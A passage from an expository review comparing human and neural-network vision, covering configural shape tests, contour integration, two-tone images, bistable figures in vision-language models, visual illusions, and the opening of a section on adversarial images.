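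Baker and Elder (2022) rearranged animal silhouettes more subtly. They cut each animal in two along a horizontal line and flipped the top half left to right, as Samet (2025) explains in *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*. In the "fragmented" version, the flipped half sat to one side of the lower half. In the "Frankenstein" version, they slid it back until the two halves formed one continuous outline. A Frankenstein bear still has a bear's head and legs, but the head faces the wrong way for the body.

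A 2022 York University study found that "Frankensteins", images of objects with their parts in the wrong places, confused people but not convolutional networks. Changes to training and design meant to make the networks more brain-like did not make them sensitive to how an object's parts are arranged (configural processing). No network accurately predicted people's answers to individual pictures.

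The effect on people varied between silhouettes. The Frankenstein version lowered recognition by 23 to 50 per cent for some that Samet selected, but by an average of only 1.4 per cent for others. People, too, may identify some animals from a single part.

Samet's brain recordings suggest that people process local shape and arrangement separately. Volunteers watched two kinds of picture alternate, each shown for half a second. A brain response common to both would repeat twice a second, so a response that repeats once a second must reflect a difference between them. Differences in local shape produced a brief response at the back of the brain, while differences in arrangement produced a longer-lasting one over the right temporal cortex, further along the visual pathway.

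### How a classifier can do without arrangement

A network that ignores how parts are arranged loses surprisingly little accuracy on photographs, as the BagNets in the previous section showed. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) use a bicycle to illustrate an odd mistake that a BagNet can make because it only averages the scores of separate patches.

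Suppose a network scores ten patches of a bicycle photograph for "bicycle" and averages the scores. The two wheels score 5 each, the frame 3, the saddle 2, and the six background patches 0, so the average is 15/10 = 1.5. A picture of five loose wheels and five background patches averages 25/10 = 2.5, so the network gives it a higher "bicycle" score than the photograph of the bicycle.

Ignoring how parts are arranged rarely causes errors on ImageNet, because the dataset contains few images of loose parts, such as heaps of wheels, and many classes can be recognised from a small patch. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, since anglers tend to hold up their catch in photographs. They also mistook typewriter keys for parts of a handheld computer. With patches 17 pixels wide, the right class was among the first five guesses 80.5 per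 cent of the time, which Brendel and Bethge considered comparable to AlexNet.

They then checked whether ordinary networks behave the same way. In a BagNet, covering two well-separated patches costs exactly as much as covering each one alone:

loss with A and B covered = loss with A covered + loss with B covered

In the bicycle example, covering one wheel lowers the average by 0.5, covering the saddle lowers it by 0.2, and covering both lowers it by 0.7, the sum of the separate effects. The effects would not add up this way in a network that used whether the saddle sits above the wheels. In VGG-16, the effects nearly added up for parts more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks departed further from this pattern.

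VGG-16 also did well on pictures after a texture program had scattered their parts, scoring 79.4 per cent compared with 90.1 on the originals. People found the scattered pictures much harder to recognize. But the program builds each picture to match statistics of feature maps like VGG's own, so part of VGG-16's high score comes from how the pictures were made. The method does not work for ResNet-50 and similar designs, for reasons researchers did not fully understand. VGG networks therefore seem unusually close to BagNets, so the 2018 silhouette results from VGG-19 may not apply to every network.

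### Scrambled blocks and segments

In *Extreme image transformations affect humans and machines differently*, Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2023) divided photographs into regions and scrambled them. They varied the size of the regions, the probability that a pixel inside a region moved, and whether whole regions changed places. The regions were either square blocks or 8, 16 or 64 irregular segments of similar pixels, with borders that tend to follow the edges of objects.

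Thirty-two people and three convolutional networks sorted the pictures into ten classes. The table compares people with ResNet-50, which would score 10 per cent by chance. People saw only three pictures per setting, the same three for everyone, so their scores are rough estimates.

| | ResNet-50, % correct | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.2 | Perfect |
| 80-pixel blocks change places | 86.3 | Perfect |
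| Half the pixels move anywhere | 83.9 | Perfect |
| All pixels move anywhere | 47.5 | About chance |

When each pixel had a one-half probability of being shuffled within its own segment, people's accuracy remained nearly perfect, while ResNet-50 scored between 71 and 76 per cent. People became less accurate than the ResNets when the shuffled pixels were moved to other segments. Malik and colleagues infer that people rely on the boundaries and contours of objects, while networks rely on colour and texture.

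That fits the results, but the comparison was uneven because the team trained each network separately on every scramble, using more than 9,000 pictures, whereas people practised on 11. Shuffling all of a picture's pixels leaves only its colours, so ResNet-50's score of 47.5 per cent shows that colour can partly separate these ten classes, and that a network will learn to use it when nothing else is left. It does not show that the network relies on colour in ordinary photographs.

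Training also explains why Malik's results appear to conflict with those of Burgert and colleagues. In Burgert's test, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept only 28 per cent of its accuracy when 36 squares were shuffled. Malik's ResNet-50 scored 85 per cent with 256 shuffled blocks because it had been trained on pictures shuffled the same way. Convolutional networks can evidently learn to do without the arrangement of an object's parts, but not all of them ignore it from the start.

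The third network, VOneResNet50, has a first stage modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. It scored below 5 per cent on most of the segment scrambles, where guessing would give about 10 per cent. A problem with its training or testing is therefore a more likely cause than its resemblance to the brain.

### The same pieces, two animals

Flipping half of a silhouette does not change a symmetrical shape, and a silhouette has no internal features to rearrange. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) avoids both limitations by using visual anagrams, each a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one layout and an elephant in the other.

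An image-generating network makes the pairs in much the same way as Chang and colleagues' mirror pictures, except that the second view is a rearrangement of the pieces instead of a reflection.

The configural shape score counts only the pairs in which a model names both animals correctly:

score = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

With nine kinds of animal, random guessing would get both pictures right about 1.2 per cent of the time (1/9 × 1/9). A model that relies only on which pieces are present must give the same answer to both pictures. If one shows a wolf and the model answers "wolf" to both, it gets one right but scores nothing for the pair. Unlike shape bias, this score cannot rise merely because a model gets worse at using texture.

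The team tested 86 trained models on 72 pairs, so each pair is worth about 1.4 percentage points.

| | Design | Learned from | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Convolutional | Labelled images | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | Labelled images | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Labelled images | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Transformer | Images without labels | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Images with text | 77.8 |
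| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Transformer | Images with text | 77.8 |

The best models scored nearly as well as people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds before a mask appeared. All of these models were transformers that had learned from text or from unlabelled images. Being a transformer was not enough, however. SigLIP and the ordinary ViT in the table are the same kind of transformer and have similar ImageNet scores (75 and 76 per cent), but SigLIP solved 56 anagram pairs and ViT only 17. Their training images also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the text.

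Methods that raise shape bias, including Geirhos and colleagues' training on restyled photographs, had little effect on the configural score. A network trained on such pictures may rely less on texture but still make little use of how an object's parts fit together.

A model might also score well by using only the seams, where moving the pieces creates new combinations of edges. The small patches that BagNets use can span the seams, yet the best BagNet solved only four pairs. Very local clues at the seams therefore cannot explain a high score, but clues of intermediate size still might, such as an eye and an ear that meet across two neighbouring pieces. A high score need not mean that a model uses the whole animal.

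### Connections between distant patches

Blocking some of the exchanges of information between a transformer's patches shows which exchanges matter. The anagram team did this with DINOv2, which divides a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. A patch could receive information only from neighbours within one or two steps in one condition, and only from patches further away in the other. The team applied the restriction at one stage of the network at a time.

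Limiting each patch's attention to neighbours within two patches sharply reduced DINOv2's anagram score, most of all in the middle stages. Limiting attention to distant patches made little or no difference. An anagram piece is between four and five patches (64 pixels) wide, so these neighbours are often all in the same piece. The ordinary ViT, which already had a low score, depended less on distant patches.

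In a second analysis, which also covered convolutional networks, the team measured how similar a model's internal descriptions were for two pictures of different animals made from the same pieces, and for two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, shared pieces made the descriptions more alike. Past the midpoint, the animal began to matter more, and by the end shared pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered more than the animal in every layer.

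Across all models, the configural score had a correlation of 0.80 with the animal's influence in the last layer. Some of this correlation is built into the measures, because a model can hardly identify both animals without representing them differently. The blocking experiment is better evidence because it changed the exchanges between patches and measured the effect on recognition.

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *When Models See Wholes*, followed this up by separating what each patch represents from where it lies. In models with high scores, information about position stayed intact into the deeper layers, while the representation of each patch's content came to reflect distant parts of the picture. For example, a patch of grey fur might be represented first as fur and later as part of a wolf's leg, with the leg's position preserved. When Doshi and colleagues removed the influence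 of context in the middle stages, the anagram score collapsed. This intervention supports the claim that the score depends on context, but the link between a high score and well-preserved position is so far only a correlation.

### Joining fragments into contours

Arrangement also matters when the parts are too small to recognize on their own. In traffic, cars, bicycles and pedestrians partly hide one another, so they reach a driver's eye as disconnected fragments. In the statement from York University, Elder warns that a traffic-monitoring system could misjudge risks if it detected only the fragments. Contour integration, the process of joining pieces of edge into one continuous line, also helps people find hidden figures.

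*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on outlines of everyday objects, such as bananas and shovels. The researchers broke each outline into short line segments or dots, which didn't show the outline's direction as the segments did. People first saw a very fragmentary version, then more complete ones until they could choose the right object from 12.

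People and networks made no errors on the original colour photographs. People scored between roughly 20 and 80 per cent on the fragments, depending on how much of the outline remained. Every network did far worse than people, and most scored only slightly above chance (8 per cent). People and some networks did better with line segments than with dots, as one would expect if they use direction to join the pieces.

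Some networks struggled even with complete outlines, so their failure on fragments is weak evidence about contour integration. The fragment results are more informative for networks that recognised the complete outlines. All the networks could recognise the colour photographs, so Herzog and colleagues conclude that object recognition is possible without contour integration.

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, asked whether a network could learn contour integration if trained for it. Their displays contained 256 small striped patches. In half of the displays, 12 of the patches lined up to form a winding path. In the matching displays, those 12 patches kept their positions but pointed in random directions, so only the alignment of the patches revealed the path.

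The team used AlexNet, which has no feedback and no connections within a layer. They trained a simple classifier on each layer in turn to detect whether a path was present. After ordinary ImageNet training, the best layer gave 68 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. Training the whole network further on such displays raised accuracy to 94.3 per cent. Shifting the patches sideways by up to 8 pixels, about half their width, reduced it almost to chance. The shift left the patches' spacing and direction nearly the same, so the network must have been using the smooth continuation of the path.

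AlexNet's receptive fields grow from layer to layer, and this growth was important for detecting paths. The team built four similar networks, called PinholeNets, whose fifth-layer units responded to areas only 11 to 33 pixels wide, compared with 195 in AlexNet. The PinholeNets still recognised ordinary photographs fairly well, with 46 to 54 per cent correct. But when the fifth layer's output was used to detect paths, their accuracy was only 52 to 71 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for AlexNet. A half-trained AlexNet that was no better than the PinholeNets at recognising photographs also reached 89 per cent, so the PinholeNets' weaker recognition of photographs does not explain the gap.

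A network that can find contours does not necessarily find them as people do. Doshi and colleagues compared how hard individual paths were for 78 people and for AlexNet. After training on paths of every curvature, the network detected sharply winding ones better than people did, and its results correlated with theirs at only 0.19. When it was trained only on gentle curves, with turns of 20 degrees between patches, the correlation was 0.77, almost as high as the people's own consistency allowed. This figure is slightly inflated because they tried 16 curvatures from 0 to 30 degrees and reported the best match. They claim that a network without feedback can do the task, contrary to theories that treat feedback or sideways connections as essential. They do not suggest that people learn contours through such training.

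### Inability or lack of training

Networks may fail to use the arrangement of an object's parts because they cannot represent it, or because training on labelled photographs does too little to teach it. In 2018 Baker's team left the question open, but suspected that even training designed to teach global shape would not make convolutional networks classify by it alone.

Most of the later evidence on the arrangement of an object's parts favours the second explanation. The anagram results rule out an inability common to all neural networks, but the top models were transformers, and Baker's suspicion concerned convolutional networks. The contour experiment is more relevant to that suspicion because it tested AlexNet, a convolutional network and one of the two in the 2018 study. However, detecting a path is a simpler task than recognising an object by its global shape.

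*Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole, 2024) tested convolutional networks trained to identify people. Moving the eyes apart, or changing the distance between nose and mouth, altered the networks' descriptions of a face more than giving it someone else's eyes or mouth. These two kinds of change are hard to match in size, but the networks were clearly sensitive to spacing. A network that has to tell thousands of faces apart needs to detect more than the presence of two eyes and a mouth.

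What a network sees during training may matter as well as its training task. *Computational origins of shape perception* reports that general-purpose networks developed shape perception when they trained on what newborn chicks or human adults see as they move around. The researchers removed one kind of experience at a time and traced this result to varied views that follow one another in time, which a collection of unrelated photographs does not provide.

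The strongest evidence for a real limitation comes from tests of relations that apply to any object. Baker and colleagues (2023) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to judge whether two shapes are the same, whether a dot lies inside a closed figure, and whether the polygon containing a dot has more sides than its neighbour. The networks learned the polygon task on figures with three to five sides but performed at chance on figures with six to ten. They were also near chance on the same-or-different task when the shapes were new. People learned all three relations from a few examples and easily applied them to new figures.

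This result may reflect the training as much as the networks themselves. The 20,000 same-or-different pictures used only 20 shapes, so a network could succeed by learning what pairs of those shapes look like. People also had years of practice at counting and comparing before the experiment. Still, recognising a wolf requires only a familiar arrangement of legs, head and tail, whereas judging that one figure "has more sides than" another must work for figures the viewer has never seen, so a network could do the first and fail at the second. Testing DINOv2 or SigLIP on the polygon task would show whether the models that solve anagrams have also learned more abstract relations like this one.

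## Images with more than one reading, and images that hide their subject

Recognising a familiar arrangement of parts is harder when the viewer first has to decide which marks belong together, or when the same marks fit two objects. The duck-rabbit is an alternating figure: viewers see a duck or a rabbit, but usually not both at once. A two-tone image, which reduces a photograph to pure black and white, may look like meaningless blotches until the viewer groups them into an object, such as a Dalmatian standing in snow. In a hidden figure, such as a word formed by the trees in a landscape, the viewer sees a complete scene from the start and may not suspect that it contains anything else.

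Viewers of an illusion can usually tell easily what the picture shows, but they see it in a way that disagrees with physical measurement. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the example of two identical grey squares, one on a white background and one on black. The square on white looks darker, although a light meter would give the same reading for both.

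### Perception as inference

Objects of different sizes, at different distances, can cast the same shadow on a wall. *Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults* uses this example to explain why vision scientists describe perception as unconscious inference. The image alone does not settle what caused it, so the visual system also has to use what it already knows. In mathematical form:

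P(reading | image) ∝ P(image | reading) × P(reading)

The left side is the probability of a reading, such as "rabbit", once the viewer has seen the image. P(image | reading) is the fit, or how likely this image would be if the reading were true. P(reading) is the prior, or how likely the reading was before the viewer saw the image. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the products for all the readings still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

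Suppose the duck and the rabbit fit a drawing equally well, at 0.3 each. If the viewer had no reason to expect either, the prior is 50:50. Multiplying each fit by its prior gives 0.15 for both, so each reading has a probability of 50 per cent. If the viewer has just been hearing about rabbits, the prior might shift to 80:20. The products are then 0.24 and 0.06, or 80 per cent for the rabbit and 20 per cent for the duck. When the fits are equal, context determines which reading is more probable. In a clear photograph of a duck, the fits might be 0.6 for the duck and 0.001 for the rabbit. With the same 80:20 prior, the rabbit's probability is below 1 per cent.

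People respond to context in this way. Brugger and Brugger (1993) found that people were more likely to see the rabbit at Easter than in October. *Changing What You See by Changing What You Know* describes a drawing in which the chin of one face is the nose of another, and hearing a young woman's voice beforehand can help a viewer see the younger face. The formula does not explain why people see only one reading at a time, or why the readings alternate as they keep looking. Eye movements and the gradual weakening of responses to an unchanging image probably contribute.

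A standard feedforward classifier has no such context. If it scores the drawing at 0.50 for duck and 0.45 for rabbit, it will give the same scores at Easter or after processing a thousand pictures of rabbits. Training on many ducks tends to raise its score for ducks, which acts something like a prior, but this prior stays fixed once training ends. An engineer could multiply the final scores by a new prior, which would be enough for the duck-rabbit. That would not help if the earlier layers had grouped the wrong patches together, so that neither score reflected the real subject.

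### Two-tone images and the photographs behind them

To make a two-tone image, a program usually blurs a photograph and then turns every pixel above a chosen brightness white and the rest black. *MooneyMaker*, which describes software for this purpose, explains that the results are hard to recognise because an edge between black and white may be the boundary of an object or only the border of a shadow. Viewers often mistake part of the background for the object, or part of the object for the background.

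A two-tone image often suddenly looks different once the viewer has seen the original photograph. According to *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, this effect can last for days, months or even a lifetime. In *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, Milne, Lisi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in 13 adults and 72 children aged about 4 to 12. Participants tried to name what a two-tone image showed, watched it fade into the photograph and back, and then had to touch two features in the two-tone version, such as a cowboy's hat and his horse's ear.

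At first sight, adults named 63 per cent of the two-tone images and the 4- to 5-year-olds named 26 per cent. After seeing the photograph, adults located the features equally well whether or not they had recognised the image at first. In a separate group of nine adults, recognition rose from 61 to 94 per cent. The youngest children gained much less, although they could name the photographs. When asked to find the hat, many touched a hat-shaped patch somewhere else. No adult made this kind of mistake on the images designed to reveal it. Children reached the adult level at about age 10 to 12.

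Milne and colleagues also tested three convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet. They made one set of two-tone images from ImageNet photographs and another from photographs the networks had never processed, and none of the networks did better on the first set. The best network, NASNet-Large, did about as well as the youngest children did at first sight, while AlexNet recognised none of the two-tone images.

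This was a weak test of whether networks can use a photograph as a clue. The human participants saw the photograph seconds before the two-tone image and knew that both showed the same thing, while the networks had processed the photograph as one of 1.3 million training images. Milne and colleagues accept that they could not assess how a cue affects already trained networks. A vision-language model that accepts several images could be tested more like the human participants, with the photograph first and the two-tone image second.

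The ability may also depend on experience with pictures. Milne and colleagues cite a study in which adults from an isolated community, who had little or no experience with pictures, benefited less from seeing the photograph than Western adults did. The benefit seems to involve signals from later visual areas of the brain to earlier ones. Drugs that interfere with this feedback make the primary visual cortex's responses to a two-tone image less like its responses to the photograph. The photograph therefore appears to affect early visual processing, an effect that multiplying a classifier's final scores could not produce.

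Experimenters don't need to show the photograph first when they use famous faces, because people already know what the celebrities look like. Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, asked people to identify ten celebrities. They also tested AlexNet and VGG19 after training both on photographs of faces. Some pictures had reversed contrast, with light and dark swapped as in a photographic negative.

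| Percentage correct | Blurred | Blurred, reversed contrast | Two-tone | Two-tone, reversed contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.1 | 69.8 | 76.2 | 53.1 |
| Networks | 96.7 | 24.2 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

People and networks were almost equal on blurred faces, so the networks had learned the task. Reversing the contrast of those faces lowered people's accuracy by 27 percentage points and the networks' by more than 72. One possible reason involves the edge filter from the first section, which gave 540 where a dark dog met a pale wall. With the contrast reversed, the same edge gives −540, which the network replaces with zero. A different filter now responds to the same outline, and later layers may never have learned to treat the two responses as equivalent.

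Reversed contrast also makes shading misleading, which may be why people found it hard too. The networks were at a further disadvantage because they were trained on ordinary photographs, whereas people have seen negatives, drawings and faces in odd lighting. The experiment cannot separate this difference in experience from a difference in how people and networks process faces.

### Hidden words and animals

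Current vision-language models have had far more varied training than those face networks. In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested eleven of them on pictures whose subject appears only when the viewer combines scattered or disguised parts. The test set, from November 2026, contains 2,813 such pictures in twelve groups, plus 800 ordinary animal photographs for comparison. Seven people answered 60 questions each. The table gives the highest model score in each group.

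| What the viewer has to find | Best model (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese text with strokes hidden | 78.1 | 62.9 |
| Chinese idiom fused into one character, easier | 1.0 | 62.9 |
| Chinese idiom fused into one character, harder | 7.7 | 42.9 |
| Animal drawn with typed symbols | 47.4 | 68.6 |
| Animal in sparse black and white patches | 88.2 | 71.4 |
| Figure in a field of coloured dots | 46.6 | 65.7 |
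| Phrase split between letters and their shadow | 78.5 | 77.1 |
| Mirror-reversed text | 78.5 | 37.1 |
| Person in an abstract portrait | 7.9 | 57.1 |
| Word hidden in a scene | 8.4 | 82.9 |
| Phrase hidden in a scene | 17.5 | 88.6 |
| Animal hidden in a scene | 5.0 | 80.0 |

Across the twelve groups, people averaged 66.4 per cent, the eleven models 18.7, and the best single model, GLM-5V-Turbo, 29.7. Different models led in different groups, but taking the best model's score in each group still gives an average of only about 39 per cent. On the ordinary animal photographs, the models averaged 78.4 per cent.

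The models beat people in four groups, three of which involve reading text. In the fourth, the animals in black and white patches, six models did better than on the ordinary photographs. This does not show that removing texture helped them, because Pu and colleagues had discarded more than 60 per cent of the converted pictures during screening, and the remaining ones may come from unusually clear photographs. They also sharpened the contrast and deleted some patches, but did not apply the blurring that makes most two-tone images difficult. In Milne's experiment, even young children found unblurred two-tone images easy.

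The clearest advantage for people was on words, phrases and animals hidden in scenes. In one picture, white ornaments on a pink bench under cherry trees spell "Faith". GPT-4o read the word, but GLM-5V-Turbo described the ornaments as seven decorative objects. The instructions had told the models that parts of the scene formed letters and to view it as if from a distance or while squinting. A person can squint, which blurs the bench and leaves the coarse shapes of the letters. The models had one attempt and no tools, so a system that can shrink or blur a picture before looking again might do better.

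Each human figure in the table is based on only 35 answers, and the team removed some pictures because people could not recognise them, which favours people. Results on the portraits may also understate the models' ability, because developers train some models not to name real people. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points on hidden words. In a smaller test, three of the models saw nine pictures at a time and had to select every one that contained a named target, without having to name anything themselves. They never selected the correct set for hidden words, whereas people did so 96 per cent of the time.

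Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.1 scored 22.3 per cent overall, while the later GPT-5.5 scored 15.6 per cent, mainly because accuracy on animals drawn with typed symbols fell from 45 to 1 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were the newest models tested from their developers, so the results may not apply to the frontier models of late 2026.

### The duck-rabbit in vision-language models

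The duck-rabbit, unlike a hidden word, has no single correct reading. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (2024) found that twelve models mostly favoured one reading of such figures. Models trained on the same images sometimes favoured different readings, and rewording the question strongly influenced the answers. Both results suggest that the language part of a model helps determine what it reports.

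In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely in five multimodal large language models (MLLMs) from the LLaVA family, which combine CLIP's image network with a language model. Since the models may have seen the famous drawing during training, the team also used the visual-anagram technique to generate 50 new pictures that look like a duck or a rabbit depending on their rotation.

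The models initially favoured the duck in the famous duck-rabbit drawing. A slight rotation or a red circle near the rabbit's mouth made the rabbit more likely, while a red circle near the duck's beak made the duck more likely. These regions roughly matched where people look when they see each animal. Adding words such as "It's Easter" also changed the answer. The same hints had almost no effect on unambiguous pictures of the other animal, as the formula predicts when one reading fits very badly.

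The models also tended to name only one animal. For the generated pictures, answers naming more than one animal had a combined probability of only about 10 per cent, even at the rotation where duck and rabbit were equally likely. When a picture showed a duck and a rabbit side by side, that probability was at least 98 per cent. The models counted one object in the ambiguous pictures and two in the side-by-side ones, so they seem to treat duck and rabbit as alternative identities of a single object.

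Takatsuki and colleagues then traced how each kind of hint worked inside one of the models. Rotating the picture or adding the circle changed the evidence for each animal in the model's representation of the image. Verbal hints acted mostly within the model's text processing, and only about 3 per cent of their effect came from changes in how the model drew information from the image into the text. A verbal hint therefore works much like the engineer's new prior, changing which answer the model favours while leaving the visual evidence nearly the same. With the two-tone images, by contrast, knowledge seems to alter early visual processing in people.

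None of these models processes a picture continuously, so the experiment could not test whether their readings alternate over time. A model may give a different answer when asked again, but a person's reading can change while they keep looking at the same drawing.

### Recalling an illusion or looking at it

Famous illusions are hard to use as tests of a model because the right answer is in many books and web pages. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by small circles looks larger than an identical circle surrounded by large ones. A model that answers "they are the same size" may have compared the circles, or it may have recognised the figure and recalled the usual explanation. An experimenter can check by making one circle actually larger, so that the recalled answer is wrong.

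Several studies use versions of this method. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?* (2025) pairs genuine illusions with fake ones that resemble them. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) covers 27 classic illusions, gradually changes the relevant sizes or brightnesses, and includes versions without the surrounding parts that cause the illusion.

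There is good evidence that models sometimes rely on recall. *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024) found that models reported illusions in pictures that only looked like famous illusions. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro even reported them in simple control pictures that were not meant to resemble an illusion. The best models did worse when the question called the picture an illusion.

The newest results are more mixed. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested two models from one developer, asking both what a figure is actually like and how it looks. People can know that two lines are equal and still see one as longer, and the models also answered the two questions differently. Some observations suggested that the models were not only recalling facts about famous figures. But for several figures, including ones that seem to move or to contain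 an invisible surface, the models gave the same answers about control pictures that cause no illusion in people. The models may also have learned from text how people describe such figures, which would let them answer "it looks longer" without any corresponding change in how they process the lines.

### Images that take the brain longer

People often need more time for difficult images, as they did for objects in unusual poses. To investigate why, Kar and colleagues found photographs that monkeys recognised well but feedforward networks did not, and compared them with control images. Activity in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT) became sufficient to identify the object about 30 milliseconds later for the images that the networks failed on than for the controls. The monkeys were equally accurate on both sets, so the delay cannot simply mean that the images were harder for them.

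The delay is consistent with feedback but does not prove it. Kar and a colleague found stronger evidence by partly inactivating a region of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex that exchanges signals with IT. MIT News' *Neural pathway crucial to successful rapid object recognition in primates* reports that recognition and IT activity both deteriorated, especially for images whose objects could be identified from IT activity only after a delay.

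A network without feedback might still perform similar computations by using extra layers where the brain uses the same neurons several times. Kar and colleagues found that very deep networks and fairly shallow recurrent ones both predicted the late IT responses better than shallower feedforward networks. Milne and colleagues mention extra depth as a possible reason why NASNet-Large, a deep network, did better on two-tone images than CORnet-S, which has feedback. But extra layers cannot replace everything that recurrence provides, because a feedforward network retains no information about the previous image.

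### Illusions that networks lack, and illusions they share

After someone watches stripes drift to the right for a while, a stationary object appears slightly too far to the left. This illusion, called the motion aftereffect, changes the object's perceived position without changing the image. In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) used it to test people, monkeys and networks. Kar is the study's senior author. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) reports that *Current Biology* published the study.

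Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes, for 30 seconds at first and for three seconds in later repeats. An object then appeared for 100 milliseconds, and they clicked where its centre had been. On average, they clicked 0.20 degrees too far left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees too far right after leftward motion, a difference of 0.33 degrees. For comparison, a thumb at arm's length is about 2 degrees wide.

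The team trained a simple program to estimate an object's horizontal position from the activity of IT neurons in monkeys, using images that were not preceded by stripes. They then applied the unchanged program to activity recorded after three seconds of moving stripes. The estimates shifted 0.71 degrees to the left after rightward motion and 0.14 degrees to the right after leftward motion, though the second shift was too small to rule out chance. The difference between the two conditions was 0.84 degrees, in the same direction as in people. The monkeys did not report what they saw, so the link to their perception is indirect.

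An ordinary feedforward network could not show this effect, since it has no memory of the stripes. The team therefore gave five networks fading responses modelled on those of the monkeys' neurons, but the resulting shifts were all below 0.002 degrees. They also tested two networks designed for video. ConvRNN, which has feedback, showed practically no shift. SlowFast showed a shift of 0.019 degrees in the same direction as people's, but about a seventeenth as large.

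The result for video networks is not fully settled, because an earlier abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2024), reported that SlowFast had a bias similar to the monkeys'. It is better established that fading responses alone do not produce the illusion. When the team applied the changes measured in the monkeys' neurons to the networks' features, the shift did appear. A network's position signals can therefore express the illusion, but since the changes came from monkeys, this does not explain how a network could produce them itself.

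Networks do reproduce some other illusions without any data from brains. Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to remove noise, blur or both from photographs, then tested them on five brightness illusions. The three smallest networks, each with two hidden layers, shifted brightness in the same direction as human perception for at least four of the five. Such effects are plausible in any system that cleans up images. The network has to use the pixels around an odd pixel to determine whether it is noise, so identical grey patches can come out different when their surroundings differ.

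Kobayashi and Nishida (2026), in *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks*, looked in neural networks for traces of shapes that people see even though no edges mark them. A program adjusted the blank part of a picture until the picture produced the same internal response in a network as the original illusion. The missing shape appeared when the program used early layers of several trained convolutional networks, but not with untrained networks or control pictures. Ordinary training on photographs therefore seems enough to produce a trace of the shape, although the experiment did not test whether the networks use that trace to recognise anything.

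Sharing an illusion is evidence that people and a network respond to context in a similar direction, but weaker evidence that they work in the same way. Gomez-Villa and colleagues also had their networks match colours, by finding the colour on a neutral background that gave the same response as a patch with coloured surroundings. The networks' matches, measured in the same units as in human experiments, differed from people's. A 17-layer network trained to remove noise failed to reproduce three of the five brightness illusions and showed only tiny effects for the other two. The smaller networks' illusions may therefore partly reflect those networks' limits, since this more powerful network was trained for the same kind of task and largely lacked them.

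The absence of an illusion is just as hard to interpret. Many vision scientists regard illusions as by-products of efficient adaptation to the natural world, which would mean that a network without them lacks something useful. But a network that correctly locates a stationary object after being shown drifting stripes is more accurate than a person who experiences the illusion. The missing adaptation matters if it also helps with other tasks, such as following moving objects, but the motion-adaptation experiment did not test this.

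## Images computed to change or preserve a network's response

Researchers can compute test images from a network itself, because they can read all its weights and calculate how each pixel affects its response. Research on illusions usually starts instead with an image that misleads people and checks whether it also misleads a network. To make an adversarial image, a program alters a picture so slightly that people hardly notice, yet the network gives a wrong answer. Such images expose features that strongly affect the network but barely affect people. A model metamer is a computed picture that causes nearly the same activity inside the network as the original, though it may look nothing like the original to people. It exposes differences that people see easily but that barely affect the network.

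### Features that predict labels but break easily

Random noise rarely has the same effect as an adversarial change of equal strength. Suppose a network's "cat" score were a plain weighted sum of its 150,528 input values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each value by 2 brightness levels in the direction that favours "cat" would raise the score by 150,528 × 2 × 0.01, or about 3,010. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically move by about 8. A real network is more complicated, but it can behave much like a weighted sum over very small changes. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, describe a well-known case in which a panda became a "gibbon" after a change too small for an ordinary image file to store.

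Adversarial images made for one network often fool others, which would be odd if they exploited only that network's accidental flaws. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that these images exploit real regularities in the training photographs. The paper's definitions are simplest with two classes, such as dogs, with label y = +1, and cats, with label y = −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all the photographs.

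usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ)

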